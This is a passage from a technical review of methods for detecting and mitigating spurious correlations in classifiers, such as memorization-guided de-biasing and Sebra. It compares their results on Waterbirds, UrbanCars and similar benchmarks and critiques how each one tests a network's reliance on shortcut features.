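A hidden bird and a misleading background both raise the error, so one score can't tell them apart. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) therefore compute two scores. They first train a network to be biased by giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss after each epoch. Then they freeze it and train a second network, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to the second network's output scores.

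If the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the second network starts with a margin of 4.6 on that picture, and the picture has little effect on its training. If the biased network gives the correct label only 10%, the second network starts at −2.2 and has to make up the difference, which it can do by learning to recognize the bird. The picture's shortcut difficulty is the biased network's loss on it, averaged over that network's training. Its causal difficulty is the average loss of the second network on its own.

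To test the scores on Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi trained separate networks on the birds alone and on the backgrounds alone. The shortcut score had a cosine similarity of 0.823 with the losses of the background network and 0.568 with those of the bird network. For the 100 pictures with the highest causal difficulty, the causal score had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the losses of the bird network.

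The last number is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with input curvature, the highest scores are probably all similar. The difference between 0.823 and 0.568 is better evidence, since it compares one list with two others. Density plots also support the method. They show that the length of $p - y$, which Mulchandani and Kim also use, was higher for bias-conflicting pictures, while the causal score was about the same whatever the background.

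Fazla and Hashemi use the scores to choose a smaller training set. They take examples with high shortcut difficulty first, which should be mostly bias-conflicting. If they keep at least 40% of the data, they fill the remaining places with the examples whose causal features are easiest, so the ones they leave out are mostly the hidden birds on matching backgrounds. They compare this with a method that uses group labels to keep every bias-conflicting example and picks the others at random. When both methods keep 60% of the data, the worst-group accuracies are:

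| Data | Full training set | 60%, others at random | 60%, others by easiest causal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.15% | 83.54% | 83.52% |
| Coloured digits | 56.61% | 54.13% | 70.80% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.15% | 75.23% | 79.40% |
| UrbanCars-B (composite pictures of cars) | 66.00% | 72.80% | 80.40% |

On three of the four datasets, leaving out the hard bias-aligned examples worked better than leaving out random ones, by 4 to 17 points, even though the random method had group labels. This comparison supports Mulchandani and Kim's account and includes a control that some of their own experiments lack.

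On Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi's method did no better than a random choice with group labels. When they kept only 10% of the pictures, their method reached 91.91% and the random choice reached 92.67%. This also weakens one of Mulchandani and Kim's results. They used group labels to remove the hardest bias-aligned pictures from Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.81% to 90.93%. But removing any bias-aligned pictures makes the groups more equal in size, and they also equalized the two classes, so balance alone could explain the gain on this dataset.

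### When the shortcut is not the easiest feature

Both the sharpness partition and the methods that collect early mistakes rely on the assumption that shortcut examples are easy to learn. In *Sebra*, Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the harder an example is to learn, the fewer shortcuts it contains. They use this assumption to rank the examples in each class by how many shortcuts they contain, instead of splitting them into two groups.

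Their method trains a network and, after each epoch, removes the examples whose correct label the network predicts with at least a set probability, such as 75%. It ranks examples by order of removal, with the most shortcut-dependent first. Removing these examples helps because an easy shortcut slows the learning of other features. In their illustration, cows usually stand on grass in daylight and camels in the desert at night. The network learns the backgrounds first, then the lighting once the examples it can classify by background are gone, and finally the animals.

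The ranking was tested on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or an animal, are both shortcuts. The method's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.85, where 1 means the correct order and a random order gives about 0. Ranking the examples by the epoch in which an ordinary network learned them gave 0.12.

The correct order in this test depends only on which shortcuts match the label, with the background counting as the stronger shortcut. It doesn't depend on how easy the car is to see, so the test can't show whether the method confuses a hidden car with a missing shortcut. Removing learned examples seems to help a lot when there are several shortcuts, since it accounts for most of the improvement, from 0.12 to 0.79.

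**Several shortcuts.** In ordinary training on UrbanCars, accuracy on the second object and accuracy on the car rose at the same time, so the order of learning hardly separated the harder shortcut from the cause. Sharpness can similarly fail to separate a picture that conflicts with the main shortcut from one that the network classifies entirely by that shortcut. Suppose the background, which is the main shortcut, contributes 3 to the margin, the second object 1 and a clear car 3. If only the background conflicts with the label, the margin is −3 + 1 + 3 = 1. If only the second object conflicts and the car is hidden, the margin is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2. The errors are 0.27 and 0.12, close enough for ordinary differences in $G$ to reverse which picture is sharper.

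**A shortcut harder than the cause.** Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for which feature a network learns first, in a simplified model where all examples have equally strong features. If $\beta_s$ is the strength of the shortcut, $\beta_c$ the strength of the causal feature and $\alpha$ the share of bias-aligned examples, the network learns the shortcut faster at the start if

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

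The shortcut has to be only 11% stronger than the causal feature when $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, but five times as strong when $\alpha = 0.6$. If the shortcut is weaker than this, the loss on bias-conflicting examples also falls from the start, though more slowly than on the others, and they no longer stand out as early mistakes.

A shortcut can harm a model without being especially easy to learn. In the CelebA experiment with glasses, the men with glasses were spread evenly over the difficulty ranking, even when half of all the men wore them. A weak line on CIFAR-10 pictures also left the ranking almost unchanged, yet it caused the model to mislabel 13.76% of the test pictures that contained it. In such cases, sharpness and other scores based on ease provide little evidence of the shortcut.

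Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, trained networks on data with no bias-conflicting examples, so the shortcut always matched the label. On coloured digits, ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure all had 0% accuracy after the colours were reversed. On Waterbirds without its two small groups, their worst-group accuracies were 23.85%, 18.75% and 22.15% respectively. Methods that give more weight to bias-conflicting examples can't work when there are none. A sharpness partition would still put 5% of the examples in its "causal" set, but all of them would be bias-aligned, and many would probably be unusual images or ones in which the bird is hidden.

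Their own method represents each picture by a list of separate factors and adds the most noise to those that correlate most strongly with the label, on the assumption that these are the shortcuts. It reached 70.3% on the coloured digits, where the assumption holds by construction because a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. On Waterbirds it reached only 31.04%. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, the bird and the background both fit the label perfectly, and the labels contain no information about which one is the cause.

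Kappiyath and colleagues cite a proof by Lin and colleagues that discovering biases without labels requires an added assumption or further information. They support their chosen assumption with a plot in the appendix to *Sebra*, in which the loss on UrbanCars falls faster for examples with shortcuts than for examples without. This confirms the assumption for one dataset. The appendix also shows mislabelled photographs and outliers at the "fewest shortcuts" end of the ranking, which is the same mistake that a sharpness partition makes.

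### Testing reliance directly

The most direct way to test whether a network uses the bird in a picture is to keep the bird and replace the background. Moving the clear bird from water to land lowers the margin from 5 to −1 in network A and from 6 to 4 in network B. Only network A changes its answer, although the loss around the original picture was flat in both networks.

When a network correctly classifies a picture of a waterbird on land, the useful test is to swap in a different land background, since water would only make the task easier. If the answer changes, the network had probably memorized something in the old background. If it stays the same, the network might be using features that waterbirds share, or it might have memorized this particular bird. Telling these two explanations apart requires testing a network that never trained on the picture.

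Fazla and Hashemi ran a related test on groups of pictures. At intervals during training, they took pictures of landbirds on land and gave the network the bird alone and the background alone. Its outputs for the background rose much faster than those for the bird. This shows, without relying on loss or sharpness, that their network learned the background first.

Most datasets are not composites, so cutting out the object takes more work and may leave traces that affect the answer. Text is easier to edit. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a quick screening step for text classifiers to use before any editing. The step is to take examples that contain a cue but whose true label contradicts it, and check whether the model predicts the cue's label more often than when the cue is absent.

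On Waterbirds, this means comparing how often a network labels landbirds as waterbirds on each background. Liu and colleagues' network did so for 26.7% of new landbird pictures with water backgrounds and 0.7% of those with land backgrounds, so it clearly relied on water. But *UNMASK* applies the comparison to training data, where it can fail. If a network has fitted every training example, both rates are zero, even if it relies heavily on the background for new pictures.

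A linear probe can show whether information about the bird or the background is present, but not whether the network uses it, as Lu and Ji's experiments show. Pal and colleagues give another example with Chroma-VAE, a method meant to remove shortcuts from a representation. It seemed robust with a classifier that compares distances between pictures, but much of the robustness disappeared when they used logistic regression or a small neural network instead. The method had only scaled the shortcut down, and the new classifiers could scale it up again. A probe's accuracy is also an average over many pictures, so it reveals little about how the network classifies any one of them.

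**Retraining without the examples.** Finding out what a set of examples taught the network requires retraining without them, as Mulchandani and Kim did with the men who wore glasses. The comparison also requires retraining without a control set of the same size and from the same class, because removing any examples changes the balance of the data.

This test would take little compute for CUPID's partition, because Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training pictures. One could delete the sharpest 5% of the waterbird pictures, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from deleting a random 5% or the 5% with the highest loss. If accuracy on new pictures of waterbirds on land fell more than it did after the random deletion, that would suggest that the network had learned to recognize the bird from the sharp pictures. If accuracy rose, that would suggest that it had mainly learned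 the background from them.
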